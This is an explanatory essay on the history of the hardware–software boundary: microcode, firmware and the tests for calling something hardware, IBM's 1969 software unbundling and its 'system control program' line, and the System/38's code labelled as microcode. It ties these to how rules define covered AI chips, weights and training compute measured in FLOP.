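# The hardware–software boundary in regulation: IBM's 1969 unbundling and the definition of covered AI compute and models

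## Hardware, software and the microcode between them

Hardware is a computer's physical equipment, and software is the programs that run on it. Laws, contracts and price lists often treat the two differently, so someone has to decide how to classify borderline cases. In 1969 the computer maker IBM began charging separately for much of its software. It later used the word "microcode" for the lowest layers of one operating system and treated them as part of the machine. People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question when they define which chips and models a rule covers.

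Microcode, in its original sense, is low-level code inside a processor. It does work that circuits could do instead, so people have been able to classify it as either hardware or software.

### How a processor adds two numbers

A processor can carry out only a fixed set of commands, called its instruction set. The System/360, a family of mainframe computers that IBM announced in 1964, had about 100 instructions, according to Shirriff's *Simulating the IBM 360/50 mainframe from its microcode*. Each instruction is a string of bits. Some of the bits, called the opcode, select the operation, and others usually give the data's location in memory.

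Smotherman (2024), in *A Brief History of Microprogramming*, works through a toy processor with four instructions and one main working register, the accumulator. (A register is a very small, fast store inside the processor.) To add two numbers held in memory, a program first uses a load instruction, which copies one number into the accumulator, and then an add instruction, which adds the other number to it. The add instruction alone takes eight steps:

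1. Copy the address of the next instruction from the program counter to the memory address register.
2. Read memory at that address, and move the program counter on by one.
3. Put the bits that arrive into the instruction register.
4. Decode the opcode, which turns out to be "add".
5. Copy the address part of the instruction to the memory address register.
6. Read memory again, which brings in the second number.
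7. Send the accumulator's contents to the arithmetic unit, and set that unit to addition.
8. Move the sum from a temporary register into the accumulator.

The load takes seven steps of the same sort, so the whole sum takes fifteen if every memory read fits into one step. One of the fifteen steps does the addition, and most of the others move bits from place to place. An electrical control signal triggers each move by opening a gate at the right moment.

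Engineers can build the control unit, which produces those signals, in two ways. In a hardwired control unit, logic gates derive each signal from the opcode and the step number. For example, the gate that lets a new value into Smotherman's accumulator opens on the seventh step of a load or the eighth step of an add. A designer who wants a different sequence has to change the circuit.

A microprogrammed control unit stores the signals in advance in a small memory called the control store, with one word for each step. The toy machine's control store has 16 words of 20 bits. In each word, 14 bits switch one control signal each, and the other six determine which word comes next. The opcode for add leads to word 8. Words 8 to 11 produce steps five to eight in the list above, and word 11 leads back to word 0, where the next instruction begins. Each word is a microinstruction, and a sequence of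 them is a microprogram. Microcode, in the strict sense, is the whole body of these words, which carry out a processor's instructions by producing its control signals. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University published the idea in 1951.

IBM relied on microcode for the System/360. *An Introduction to Microprogramming* (IBM, 1971) explained to customers that Models 30, 40, 50, 65 and 75 all offered programmers the same instructions, but only the Model 75 implemented them in circuitry. The other four used microprograms, and each model had its own set of microinstructions. The cheap Model 30 handled eight bits at a time and needed four passes for a 32-bit addition. The Model 50 did the addition in a single microinstruction, which also stored the result, recorded its sign and tested for overflow. A customer's software could run on any of these models, whether a circuit or a short program carried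 out the "add" instruction.

Cost largely decided whether a computer's control unit was hardwired or microprogrammed. Shirriff notes that the cost of a hardwired unit rises roughly in line with the number of instructions, while a microprogrammed unit has a roughly fixed cost plus a small amount for each added instruction. As those costs changed, functions moved between software, circuits and microcode. In *Fourth-Generation Software*, published in the trade magazine *Datamation*, the software specialist Ascher Opler (1967) gave the example of floating-point addition, which handles numbers with a fractional part and an exponent. It was a subroutine in the first generation of computers, a circuit in the second, and microcode in the microprogrammed machines of the third.

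In the 1980s, fast memory on or near the chip and better design tools made hardwired control attractive again, and designers moved some instructions from microcode back into circuitry. According to Smotherman, IBM's z10 mainframe has about three quarters of its instructions in circuitry. In many current processors compatible with Intel's x86 design, circuits decode the simple instructions directly and microcode handles the most complex ones.

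### Control stores, firmware and operating systems

In most early System/360 models the control store was read-only, so the computer could not alter it, although people could change it physically. The Model 50 kept its microcode on sheets of etched copper, each holding 17,600 bits, and a service engineer could correct a design error by replacing a sheet. The Model 30 kept its microcode on plastic cards the size of a punched card.

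A writable control store is ordinary read-write memory used to hold microcode. In the Model 145 of the System/370, IBM's next family of computers, microcode and customers' programs shared one physical memory. A register marked the boundary between them, and only the position of code relative to that boundary distinguished microcode from other code in the memory. In IBM's example, a machine with 288K bytes used 32K for microcode and left 256K for programs. Ordering more input and output features could move the split to 34K and 254K. The memory lost its contents when the power went off, so the microcode had to be reloaded first each time the machine was switched on. Smotherman reports that IBM invented the eight-inch floppy disk to improve the distribution of microcode corrections and diagnostic routines, and used it with the Model 145 in 1971.

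Microcode also differs in how much one microinstruction does. Horizontal microcode uses wide words, 90 bits in the Model 50 and 100 in the Model 65, with a separate field for each piece of equipment, so one microinstruction can control many operations at once. Vertical microcode uses short words, 16 bits in the System/370 Model 135, each with an operation code and a few operands. It needs more steps but wastes less space, and it resembles an ordinary program. Both kinds work only on the hardware they were written for. A microprogram for the Model 145 would not run on the Model 135, although both machines ran the same customer software.

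Fuller, Lesser and colleagues (1974), a group at Carnegie-Mellon University and the Digital Equipment Corporation, thought it "fruitless" to search for technical features that cleanly separate microcode from other code. Definitions had relied on wide instruction formats, the lack of a program counter, direct access to the real registers, and the relative speed of the two memories. For each of these, *Microprogramming and Its Relationship to Emulation and Technology* points to existing processors that lacked the feature but that everyone recognised as microprogrammed. The group preferred to define microprogramming by its task, emulation, which means carrying out one set of instructions by means of another. This definition is broad enough to include a shared minicomputer on which users can write only in BASIC, since it emulates a BASIC machine much as the hidden processor in a BASIC desk calculator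 does. The group conceded that there was a good case for dropping the word "microprogramming" altogether.

"Firmware" is an even looser term. Opler coined it in the same *Datamation* article for microprograms that someone could load into a control store to specialise a computer for one purpose, such as imitating another computer. The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s editor Sheidlower (2009) confirmed in *Antedating of "Firmware"* that Opler's sentence is the dictionary's first quotation for the word. The word later came to cover microcode of any kind, and then anything stored in read-only memory, including a personal computer's start-up routines. Those routines consist of ordinary machine instructions, so they are firmware but not microcode. "Firmware" now refers mainly to where code is stored and how hard it is to change, while "microcode", used strictly, refers to what the code does.

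An operating system, one level higher, is a set of programs written in the ordinary instruction set that start other programs and share memory, processor time and devices among them. The division between hardware and software has shifted here too. The Honeywell 800 had circuits for running several programs at once, but third-generation machines left that work to a control program, the core of the operating system. Control of printers, tapes and disks also moved from circuits to the control program. Opler (1966) pointed out in *New Directions in Software 1960-1966* that a designer could not build circuits for a hundred or more devices, many of which did not yet exist. A month later, he predicted in *Datamation* that large parts of the control program would move into firmware. IBM later extended the word "microcode" to much larger bodies of system code than the strict sense allows.

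### Four tests of "hardware"

People who call something hardware may mean at least four things: that it is a physical object, that it is hard to change, that the machine cannot work without it, or that the maker supplies it with the machine. Miller's encyclopedia entry *Hardware and Software* uses the first two tests and adds another, whether a thing's main purpose is physical or symbolic. Microcode seems to be both hardware and software by that test, because its words are symbols whose only use is to open and close gates.

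The four tests give the same result for a wired circuit, which is probably why nobody needs to separate them in everyday speech, but they give different results at higher layers.

| | Physical object? | Hard to change? | Needed for the machine to work? | Supplied by the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microcode in read-only memory | Partly: a pattern fixed in a part | Fairly: an engineer swaps the part | Yes | Yes |
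| Microcode loaded from disk | No | Not physically, though the maker may restrict it | Yes | Nearly always |
| Operating system | No | No | Depends on what "work" means | Often, but others can write one |

The Model 145's microcode belongs with the operating system if classified by physical form and ease of change, since both arrive as data and occupy the same kind of memory, but with the circuits if classified by necessity and source. Moving a microprogram from an etched sheet to a disk changes its physical form and makes it easier to modify, but does not change its function.

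Each test also has a weakness. Physical form doesn't clearly separate software from hardware because every program exists in some physical medium, as the philosopher James Moor argued in 1978. He concluded that the distinction is a practical one, and that one professional's software may be another's hardware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* presents his view alongside a more recent proposal by Duncan, who defines software as a set of coded instructions that specify what a machine must do, and hardware as the artefact that carries them out. These definitions are tidier, but microcode still fits both. It is a set of instructions for the circuits, but to a programmer working above the microcode, it and the circuits are a single artefact that carries out "add".

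How hard code is to change depends partly on who is trying to change it. Sometimes the obstacle is the material, as with etched copper, and sometimes it is only a lock. Opler expected manufacturers to lock the card reader used to load firmware so that only specialists could use it. Third-generation computers already had a protected mode that stopped ordinary programmers from altering the control program. A maker can therefore make code "hard" without changing it, by restricting access to it.

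The necessity test leaves the most room for argument. Opler wrote in 1966 that the hardware "requires the control program" to do its computing, and on that reading an operating system is as much a part of the machine as its circuits. A narrower reading counts only what the machine needs to carry out an instruction, which includes microcode but not the operating system. A Model 145 with an empty control store cannot carry out any System/370 instructions, but with microcode and no operating system it can carry out any that someone loads. Few customers would pay for a computer in that state, so the test could instead count whatever the machine needs for practical use. That would include the operating system, but it is hard to say why it should stop there, since a business may have no practical use for a computer without its payroll program.

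The easiest test is who supplies a layer, but it is probably the least informative because the answer depends on business practice. In his 1967 forecast of fourth-generation computers, Opler expected only the circuitry to come exclusively from the manufacturer. Independent firms could also supply the microcode, control programs and utilities. Digital Equipment Corporation later sold an optional control store for its VAX-11/780 that users could fill with their own microcode. IBM warned customers that its engineering changes might invalidate any microprograms they wrote.

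A rule that refers to "hardware" without defining it leaves these questions open, and much then depends on the rule's purpose. In Miller's summary of the law, patents protect hardware designs and copyright protects programs. American courts eventually had to decide whether microcode counted as a program under copyright law.

### Accelerators, weights and FLOP

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do very large numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. The most familiar are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Like the computers described above, an accelerator comes with layers of firmware and software and is of little use without them.

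The multiplications and additions serve a neural network, the kind of AI model at issue in most current rules. Each unit of the network takes a list of input numbers, multiplies each by a stored number, and adds up the products:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the inputs, and the w's are the weights. A further simple operation usually follows the sum. A large model has billions of weights or more, and they determine what it outputs for a given input. The weights are stored on disk as a file of numbers, which anyone with access can copy.

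A model's weights come from training rather than being entered by hand. A computer starts with more or less random values, runs the model on examples, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats these steps a very large number of times. Fine-tuning continues this process from existing weights, usually with far fewer examples, to adapt the model to a task or a style of answer. It changes the weights, sometimes only a small share of them, but not the form of the calculation.

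A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as the addition that Opler followed from subroutine to circuit to microcode. A unit with 1,000 inputs has 1,000 weights and requires about 2,000 FLOP each time it runs, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Confusingly, people use the abbreviation for both a total number of operations and a speed. A chip with a speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would complete about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day at full speed, and 10,000 such chips would complete about 8.6 × 10²⁵ in a hundred days, though real training runs fall well short of full speed. Speed is a property of the chip, however its owner uses it, while a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

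## What IBM separated in 1969 and what it kept in the price of the machine

Through most of the 1960s, a customer who rented or bought an IBM computer paid one price for the machine, the operating system, programming languages and a library of application programs. The price also covered training for the customer's staff and the work of IBM's systems engineers, who helped plan the installation and wrote much of the customer's code. The industry called this bundling, and most other mainframe makers did it too.

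Hugh Williams and Burton Grad, who both worked on IBM's unbundling plans, described the company's library of free programs in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985). IBM sorted the programs into four types, largely by who had written them. Type I programs, mostly system code, came from the product divisions, which designed the machines. Type II programs, mostly applications, came from the Data Processing Division, which sold the machines. IBM staff wrote Type III programs for particular customers, and customers wrote Type IV programs themselves. IBM's managers judged software mainly by how much hardware it would help to sell.

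That made it hard for anyone else to sell programs. Applied Data Research (ADR), a software company in Princeton, sold Autoflow, a program that drew flowcharts of other programs' logic. IBM gave its System/360 customers a program called Flowcharter that did the same job. In August 1967, according to *Intangible Machines*, a history of software in American patent law, ADR's patent counsel wrote to IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, that offering Flowcharter for "free" would destroy Autoflow's market. Marshall denied that IBM was liable.

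### A choice made under legal threat

IBM's own lawyers were less confident. Watts Humphrey, who ran IBM's programming development, recalled in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10* that the lawyers considered tie-in sales, which require buyers of one product to take another, illegal in themselves if a court judged the seller to be a monopoly. According to the legal scholar Tim Wu in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, Marshall thought IBM would lose if it had to defend tying software to hardware.

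Grad described another risk in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Burton Grad (IBM)* (2007). IBM gave some customers far more help than others for the same price, so those who got less could sue for the service they had paid for.

Control Data, a rival computer maker, sued IBM in 1968, mainly accusing it of announcing machines that did not really exist in order to hurt sales of Control Data's own. In December 1968 IBM's head, Thomas Watson Jr., announced that the company would unbundle, and he set up a task force of more than a hundred people to work out how. He most wanted to avoid a government suit, because a finding of monopoly would have let private claimants seek triple damages. Marshall and another IBM attorney, Nicholas Katzenbach, both former senior Justice Department officials, had told him that a voluntary change would probably prevent such a suit. Grad gave this account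 second-hand in the Computer History Museum's *ADAPSO Reunion Workshop* (2002), a discussion among veterans of a software and services trade association.

The advice turned out to be wrong. On 17 January 1969, three days before President Johnson left office, the Justice Department sued IBM for monopolising the market for general-purpose computers and asked the court to break up the company. It charged, among other things, that IBM's single price for hardware, software and support held back an independent software industry. Grad thought IBM was now worse off, because it had been sued despite promising to unbundle and the government could treat that promise as an admission. ADR filed its own suit in April.

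On 23 June 1969, IBM announced separate prices for 17 programs and for much of its training and engineering help. In a marketing letter that August, IBM (1969) summarised the American decision as separate charges for certain systems engineering activities, most future programs and most customer courses. Charging began on 1 January 1970, but customers who already had the programs kept them without paying.

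In return, IBM cut its hardware prices by 3%. The cut angered people more than anything else in the announcement. Luanne Johnson, who had read the press coverage from the time, said as the interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Arch McGill* (1985) that many people had put the true cost of the software and services at 10% to 15%. One commentator complained that IBM was only reversing a 3% price rise from a few months earlier. Several journalists concluded that the company had used the antitrust threat as an excuse to open new markets that it could dominate.

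IBM chose to unbundle because it feared losing in court; no court or statute ordered it to, and the government never won a remedy. Control Data had compiled a large file of evidence that the Justice Department hoped to use, but it settled in 1973 and handed the file to IBM, which promptly destroyed it. The government's case came to trial in 1975. Stapp (2020) recounts in *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* that it ended on 8 January 1982, when William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, called it "without merit" and dropped it. By then IBM had been selling software separately for twelve years.

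### The programs that stayed free

Only three members of the task force dealt with software. Ted Climis led them, Williams represented the product divisions, and Grad represented the Data Processing Division. By April 1969 they had more or less agreed to price every application, but were still arguing about system software. The product divisions did not want to price any of it, while the lawyers and others insisted that IBM had to do something. The compromise became known inside the company as "the line".

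IBM coined the term "system control program" (SCP) for the software it kept in the price of the machine. Williams defined it to the Computer History Museum as software "deemed" to be "essential to run the hardware". He and Grad reconstructed the division from memory sixteen years later and were unsure about some programs, but the main items are clear enough.

| Program | What it did | After unbundling | Could the machine work without it? |
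|---|---|---|---|
| OS/360, DOS/360 | Main operating systems | Free | Not in any practical sense |
| TSO | Let many people share a computer from terminals | Free | Yes |
| ISAM, VSAM | Organised and found records in files | Free | Yes |
| Assembler | Turned symbolic instructions into machine instructions | Free | Yes, if someone had already translated the programs |
| Cobol, Fortran, RPG | Higher-level programming languages | Priced | Yes, on the same condition |
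| CICS | Handled transactions from many terminals | Priced | Yes |
| IMS | Managed databases | Priced | Yes |
| ALIS, PALIS | Insurance applications | Priced | Yes |

The line also determined what a customer could do with the code. IBM called its priced programs "program products", and a user had to sign a licence agreement to get one. System control programs came with no licence, and Williams recalled that IBM didn't copyright their code. People at IBM debated whether the company could license a program without pricing it separately, and decided it couldn't.

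Two announcements from the following year show the difference. IBM (1970) offered stockbrokers a package called BASE, which kept customer accounts and followed up failed deliveries of securities, for $800 a month. In another notice, IBM (1970) promised better performance and more flexibility in a new release of DOS/360. Because DOS/360 was an operating system, these improvements were included in the price of the machine.

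### Was "essential to run" a workable test?

The description is fair for the core of an operating system if "run" means doing useful work rather than executing instructions. But the fact that a product is essential is no reason for or against pricing it separately.

Grad remembered one of the analogies that IBM's people tried out, in which a manufacturer has to deliver a car with a set of tyres on it. Williams replied that a car won't run without tyres, but the buyer can get them from someone else. He thought petrol was the closer comparison, and "obviously therefore you have to price gas". He said lawyers loved these analogies because they did not understand programming.

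To argue that the operating system should be "free" because it was "essential", IBM needed another premise, which Williams supplied. He reasoned that only the company that made the hardware would ever invest in writing an operating system for it. If that had been true, bundling would have shut nobody out. But he conceded that the personal computer had probably disproved it, and the premise was suspect even in 1969, since few firms would invest in competing with a product that IBM gave away. He also said, more bluntly, that IBM couldn't market its hardware without the operating system, so a free market in operating systems would be "totally disastrous" for hardware sales. That may well have been the real motive, and it is close to what a plaintiff in a tying case would try to prove.

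The product divisions had a more respectable argument, which was that choosing whether to put a function in the hardware or the operating system was an engineering trade-off, so the two belonged together. This is partly right, because pricing the operating system separately would have made every shift of a function between it and the hardware a pricing decision as well. But the same was true of programs that IBM did price separately. IBM later added a hardware feature that was supposed to speed up its sorting program, and Grad remembered sorting as one of the utilities IBM priced in 1969.

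In borderline cases, the test gave results that are hard to defend. TSO, the Time Sharing Option, was free even though a computer could run jobs one after another without it. ADR sold a competing product, and its founder Martin Goetz told the Computer History Museum that IBM's plan to bundle TSO finally led the company to go to court, after four years of disputes over free software.

IBM kept the assembler free for a different reason: programmers needed a language in which to maintain the rest of the system. That reason concerns maintaining software rather than running a machine, and it also applied to RPG, a language for producing business reports that was standard on IBM's small computers. Someone on the task force made that case for keeping RPG free, but, as Williams said, "one didn't succeed." IBM charged separately for RPG, even though customers, in Williams's words, "more or less needed"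 it when they bought the hardware. Nearly every buyer of a System/3 bought a copy, and Grad believed it was the first of the priced programs to make money.

CICS is perhaps the most telling case. It ran under the main operating system but did an operating system's jobs, scheduling work, dividing up resources and keeping users' programs from interfering with one another. Goetz called it a "sub-operating system" and said that IBM could logically have treated it as part of the operating system. Grad explained why it didn't. The product divisions had shown no interest in such software, so the Data Processing Division had built CICS with an electricity company and IMS with an aerospace firm. When the task force could not tell whether a program like IMS was a system program or an application, it "somewhat arbitrarily" let the division that had written it decide.

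Even who wrote a program did not always predict whether IBM charged for it. VM, an operating system that let one machine behave like several, belonged to the Data Processing Division for years and was free. IBM charged for TSS, another time-sharing system, long before it charged for DOS, although TSS was just as essential to the few customers who ran their machines on it.

Grad said in 1985 that IBM had simply announced where the line would go, and that "there was no underlying theoretic argument that would back up the position". He had expected a strong lawsuit to overturn it within three to five years, but none did. ADR settled for $2 million about a year after suing, and Goetz said the company did not go on fighting over TSO. The line lasted without any court examining it, so its survival is poor evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

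### How operating systems got a price

The main operating systems were still free in the mid-1970s. By the end of the decade IBM was charging for all of them. It introduced the charges piece by piece, usually by putting a price on the next major version of a program.

One reason was that software had turned out to be a business. The task force thought IBM could sell more than a hundred copies of CICS, but the marketing staff laughed and would support a forecast of only about 40. By Grad's count, IBM eventually sold 15,000. He said CICS and IMS were eventually worth billions of dollars to the company, though most of the other original programs did poorly. Williams remembered that once people inside IBM understood this, they wanted to "make a business out of all of it".

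Free operating systems had also begun to help IBM's competitors. A customer who received one with an IBM machine could use the same unlicensed code on its next five machines, from any supplier. Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of the System/360, left IBM in 1970 to build mainframes that ran its software, and leasing companies competed with IBM by renting out its machines. Both could rely on operating systems that IBM had paid to develop. Grad told the Computer History Museum in 2007 that IBM would have been better off charging for all its operating systems from the start.

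IBM charged for DOS and VM, but this did not bring in rivals. In 1985 Williams called them "marvelous moneymaking machines" and said that nobody was really competing with either.

### Did the lawsuits create the software industry?

IBM's main reason for unbundling was almost certainly to avoid a Justice Department suit. Williams said so, and added that the company would have put unbundling off for another five years if it could. McGill, a former IBM marketing executive, called it "a legal decision". The economists Fisher, McKie and Mancke argued in 1983 that IBM mainly wanted to cut the cost of supporting its customers, but Wu thinks that Watson's autobiography, published in 1990, ended that controversy. The witnesses are not fully independent, since Grad took part in both of the 1985 interviews. Still, Williams and McGill gave their accounts five years before Watson's book came out, and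 the motive they described, fear of losing in court, does not especially flatter their former employer.

The lawsuits' effect on the software industry is much harder to determine. Showalter and Edelson make the boldest claim in *Captured Innovation*, that enforcement gave birth to the whole industry. They write that, to their knowledge, the United States had no independent software companies at the end of 1968. That can't be right, because ADR had been selling Autoflow since 1965. *Intangible Machines* reports more than 100 proprietary programs on the market by 1967, with sales of about $4 million, and cites a count of over 3,000 independent software and service companies by 1968. Most of those firms wrote programs to order or sold services, but the product business had clearly begun.

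The market for software products had other causes too. The number of computers in the United States rose from about 4,000 in 1960 to 48,500 in 1970, and there weren't enough programmers to write custom code for them all. The System/360 mattered at least as much. Before it, IBM alone had at least seven incompatible designs, and a program written for one would not run on the others. Afterwards, a software company could write a product once and offer it to thousands of customers.

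Wu, more cautiously, accepts that software might have become a separate product without the antitrust case, but argues that the case sped up the change. IBM's decision signaled to customers that software was worth paying for, and it removed a free competitor from many product lines. Stapp replies that unbundling would likely have happened anyway, because companies have bundled and unbundled products throughout the history of computing. This is plausible over the long run, but it gives no reason to expect the change in 1969 or soon after, and Wu's claim is mostly about timing.

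IBM's internal history offers some support to both of them. McGill and his colleagues had been pressing before 1969 to charge for applications, largely because their budgets were too small, so some of the pressure to unbundle had nothing to do with the Justice Department. But they were losing the argument. McGill complained that the most powerful executives were "hardware people" with no feel for software, and the forecast of 40 copies for CICS suggests that the sales side saw no market either. IBM's later decision to charge for operating systems is ambiguous evidence that it would have charged for software without legal pressure, because the decision came after years of profits from programs it had priced under that pressure, and while the government's trial was still going on.

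Showalter and Edelson argue more convincingly that the steady run of public and private suits in the 1970s kept IBM from going back to bundling after its attempt to head off the government had failed. They are probably right about a full return to bundling, but the suits did not prevent every new tie. In 1978, with the trial under way, IBM linked CICS to its database software for smaller systems. Lee Keet, whose company sold a rival to CICS and had more than 20% of the market, told the Computer History Museum that he went to IBM to protest. He said IBM's representatives agreed that it was a tie-in and told him he could sue, but he decided to walk away.

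The lawsuits seem to have brought unbundling forward by some years, perhaps the five that Williams mentioned, in an industry that was already growing. The effect of unbundling varied by product. After IBM began charging for IMS, companies such as Cincom and Software AG built large businesses selling databases for IBM mainframes. Operating systems stayed free for most of another decade, and no major competitor ever appeared. Grad thought this was because IBM had left them in the bundle, which gave competitors no opening. But operating systems were also harder to write and more closely tied to the machine, so bundling doesn't fully explain the lack of competitors.

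## The System/38: operating-system code called microcode

On 24 October 1978 IBM announced the System/38, a business computer that its laboratory in Rochester, Minnesota, had designed to replace the small System/3. The designers split the operating system's work between two layers of code. IBM sold the upper layer as a priced program, but it called the lower one microcode and treated it as part of the machine. According to a widely repeated explanation, IBM chose the word because of unbundling, so that it could keep including this code in the price of the hardware. IBM's own papers describe in detail what the code did, but there is much less evidence about why IBM chose the name.

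### From the operating system down to the circuits

IBM (1978) published papers by about 50 of the machine's developers as *IBM System/38 Technical Developments*. In the opening paper, Glenn Henry, who managed the System/38's programming, described the product as a machine and three licensed programs: the Control Program Facility (CPF), the programming language RPG III, and a set of database utilities. He divided the machine into three layers, the physical hardware and two layers of microprogramming.

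CPF was the layer that users and operators dealt with. According to Datapro Research Corporation's *IBM System/38* (1980), a report for computer buyers, it managed jobs, queued their input and output, passed messages, saved and restored files, and provided a single command language. Henry wrote that CPF provided the functions of an operating system.

CPF ran on the Machine Interface, the set of instructions that IBM offered to programmers in place of the processor's own. A conventional instruction set moves and combines strings of bits at numbered places in memory. The Machine Interface worked mostly on "objects", such as files, indexes, queues, programs and user profiles. *The IBM System/38* (Dahlby, Henry and colleagues, 1978) explained that a program could use an instruction to add a record to a file but could not see or alter the bytes in which the machine stored that file. A single add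 instruction worked on numbers of every type and length. Programs didn't handle physical addresses, and they didn't have to distinguish between data in memory and data on disk.

The vertical microcode carried out these instructions. It managed storage and processes, as the core, or kernel, of an operating system usually does. It also contained the database and the translator that prepared customers' programs to run. IBM kept it in main memory, alongside programs and data. Programmers wrote much of it in a high-level language, and a compiler turned that code into individual instructions. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Glenn Henry* (2017), Henry recalled a lot of "microcode" below the interface, but said his team had simply written it in PL/1, IBM's language for system programs.

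The horizontal microcode, which lay beneath the vertical microcode, was much closer to microcode in the strict sense. It implemented the fairly conventional internal instruction set that the vertical microcode ran on. The processor fetched 32-bit microinstructions from a control store and executed one per cycle. The control store held about 4,000 microinstructions (16 kilobytes) on the smaller model and about 8,000 (32 kilobytes) on the larger, while main memory started at 512 kilobytes.

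Even this layer did some of an operating system's work. Requests for the processor waited in a list in main memory, and a task dispatcher, which R.L. Hoffman and Frank Soltis described in IBM's 1978 book, gave control to the task with the highest priority. If that task needed a message that had not yet arrived, the dispatcher set it aside and chose another. Hoffman and Soltis noted that a software supervisor had traditionally built this kind of multitasking on top of the hardware's interrupt signals.

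The circuits came last: 29 logic chips, with about 20,000 circuits between them, on a board measuring 10 by 15 inches.

A customer's program that adds an order to a file would use every layer:

1. The RPG III compiler, running on CPF, turns the program into Machine Interface instructions and a dictionary that describes the data they use.
2. The vertical microcode translates the instructions into internal ones and stores the result as a program object. It does this before the program runs, to save time later.
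3. When the program reaches the instruction to add a record, database routines in the vertical microcode put the order in the file and update every index to it.
4. The horizontal microcode carries out each internal instruction as a series of microinstructions.
5. The circuits respond to each microinstruction.

Dahlby and colleagues called the translated program in step 2 an "executable microcode structure". By that usage, a customer's own payroll program became microcode once the machine had translated it.

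### Which layers were hardware?

The Machine Interface was a specification, so it can't be hardware or software in the way the layers on either side of it can. The four tests of "hardware" give these results for the other layers.

| | Physical object? | Hard to change? | Needed for the machine to work? | Supplied by the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPF | No | No | Not to carry out an instruction, but in practice yes | Yes |
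| Vertical microcode | No: code in main memory | Not physically, but customers had no access | Yes | Yes |
| Horizontal microcode | No: code in a writable control store | Not physically, but customers had no access | Yes | Yes |
| Circuits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers in every column are the same for the System/38's vertical microcode, its horizontal microcode, and the microcode that the System/370 Model 145 loaded at start-up. Anyone who accepted the Model 145's microcode as part of the machine would struggle to exclude the System/38's vertical microcode on any of these grounds. The vertical microcode also carried out one set of instructions by means of another, which fits Fuller and colleagues' broad definition, so IBM's label was not false.

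The vertical microcode differed from CPF in two ways. First, IBM barred customers from the lower layers. Henry wrote that the boundaries inside the machine were "not available for external use". Second, the machine needed the vertical microcode to carry out its instructions, though this depended on where IBM had put the Machine Interface. A System/370 instruction was something like "add", which the machine could carry out with no operating system present. On a System/38, "add a record to this file" was an instruction, which required database code. If IBM had offered programmers the internal instruction set instead, the same database code would have been a program that the machine could do without.

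The narrow reading of the necessity test counts only what a machine needs to carry out an instruction. But the maker decides what counts as an instruction, and can make a function essential by raising the level of the instruction set. This is a serious problem for the narrow reading, even though it looks more objective than asking what a customer needs for practical use.

The people who built the System/38's vertical microcode seem to have had little doubt that they were writing software. In his 1978 paper, Henry wrote that the machine's instructions provided many of the supervisory and resource-management functions "previously found in operating systems". On the website of his private collection of old computers, Glenn's Computer Museum, he lists microcode first among the "system software" he managed for the System/38, ahead of the operating system and the compilers. The abstract of *Oral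 history interview with Glenn Henry* (Henry, 2001) describes a project in which software largely drove the definition of the hardware.

### Where the legal explanation comes from

People often treat three claims about the System/38 as one: that IBM called operating-system code microcode, that it did so for legal reasons, and that the name changed how IBM priced the code or how the law treated it.

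IBM's 1978 papers use "microcode" and "microprogramming" throughout for everything between the circuits and the Machine Interface, and IBM was still publishing manuals with "Vertical Microcode" in their titles in 1985.

The claim that IBM called this code microcode for legal reasons usually rests on one book, the second edition (1997) of Soltis's *Inside the AS/400*, which is about the System/38's successor. Soltis was in a good position to know. He told Woodie (2008), in *Soltis Exiting IBM, But He's Not Leaving the '400*, that he moved to Rochester in November 1968 and that his first assignment was to design the replacement for the System/3, which became the System/38. But that edition appeared nearly twenty years after the System/38 was announced, and one retrospective account is weak evidence of a whole company's motives.

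IBM had already promised to unbundle when the government filed its antitrust case in 1969, so the usual story is wrong that the case forced IBM to sell its software separately. The story could still be right that IBM used the word "microcode" to classify the System/38's low-level code as hardware. IBM announced the System/38 three years into the trial, and a company on trial over its pricing has good reason to be careful about how it describes its products.

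Soltis gave other reasons elsewhere. In their 1978 paper, he and Hoffman said the designers wanted to use new technology to put certain high-level functions into hardware and microcode, while leaving room to change the division later. In 2008 he told Woodie that the interface was meant to let the hardware evolve quickly without affecting customers' applications. He mentioned no legal reason either time. That isn't strong evidence against one, because IBM was unlikely to print one in a technical volume during the trial, and Woodie didn't ask about the name.

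Henry's recollections for the Computer History Museum are more useful, since he claimed the interface as his own idea and had left IBM long before he gave them. His account of the System/38 covers hardware, software, schedules and office politics, but doesn't mention unbundling or antitrust.

### The engineers' reasons

Henry's main reason was freedom to change the processor. He expected the hardware to improve every year or two and saw no reason why customers should have to change their software each time. If programs used only the Machine Interface, IBM could replace everything below it and translate the old programs again. David Schleicher, who managed part of the project, recalled the same aim in *An Interview with David L. Schleicher* (Charles Babbage Institute, 2006), saying the designers hoped the architecture could absorb new technology for perhaps 20 or 30 years. It lasted longer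 than that. IBM later moved the product line to an entirely different family of processors, and Henry said in 2017 that the original interfaces were still there.

Speed was another, more complicated reason. On an earlier Rochester machine, the System/32, programs ran slowly because a small microprogrammed processor imitated the System/3's instructions. Henry rewrote the core of the disk operating system in the processor's own microcode, which made it much faster. For the System/38, he and Dahlby argued that a single version of a complex function inside the machine would reduce overhead across the whole system. But Henry said that colleagues fought the high-level interface for seven years because they expected it to slow the machine down, and admitted that on the first model it did. Speed is therefore a good reason to move particular functions into low-level code, but does little to justify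 hiding all of that code behind such an interface.

A third motive was commercial. Wayne Evans, who co-wrote the paper on CPF's command language in IBM's book, remembered a winter meeting at which Henry ended the argument over the interface. Evans said Henry explained that the abstract machine would protect IBM's investment from "clone hardware vendors", and offered to transfer anyone who would not go along. A contributor named Steve copied Evans's recollection to a mailing list for users of IBM's mid-sized computers. Barsa (2004), in *Who is Glenn Henry?*, also wrote that dividing microcode from CPF kept anyone from being able to "knock off" the System/38 as companies were doing with the System/360. Barsa had never met Henry, so his version gives Evans's account little support.

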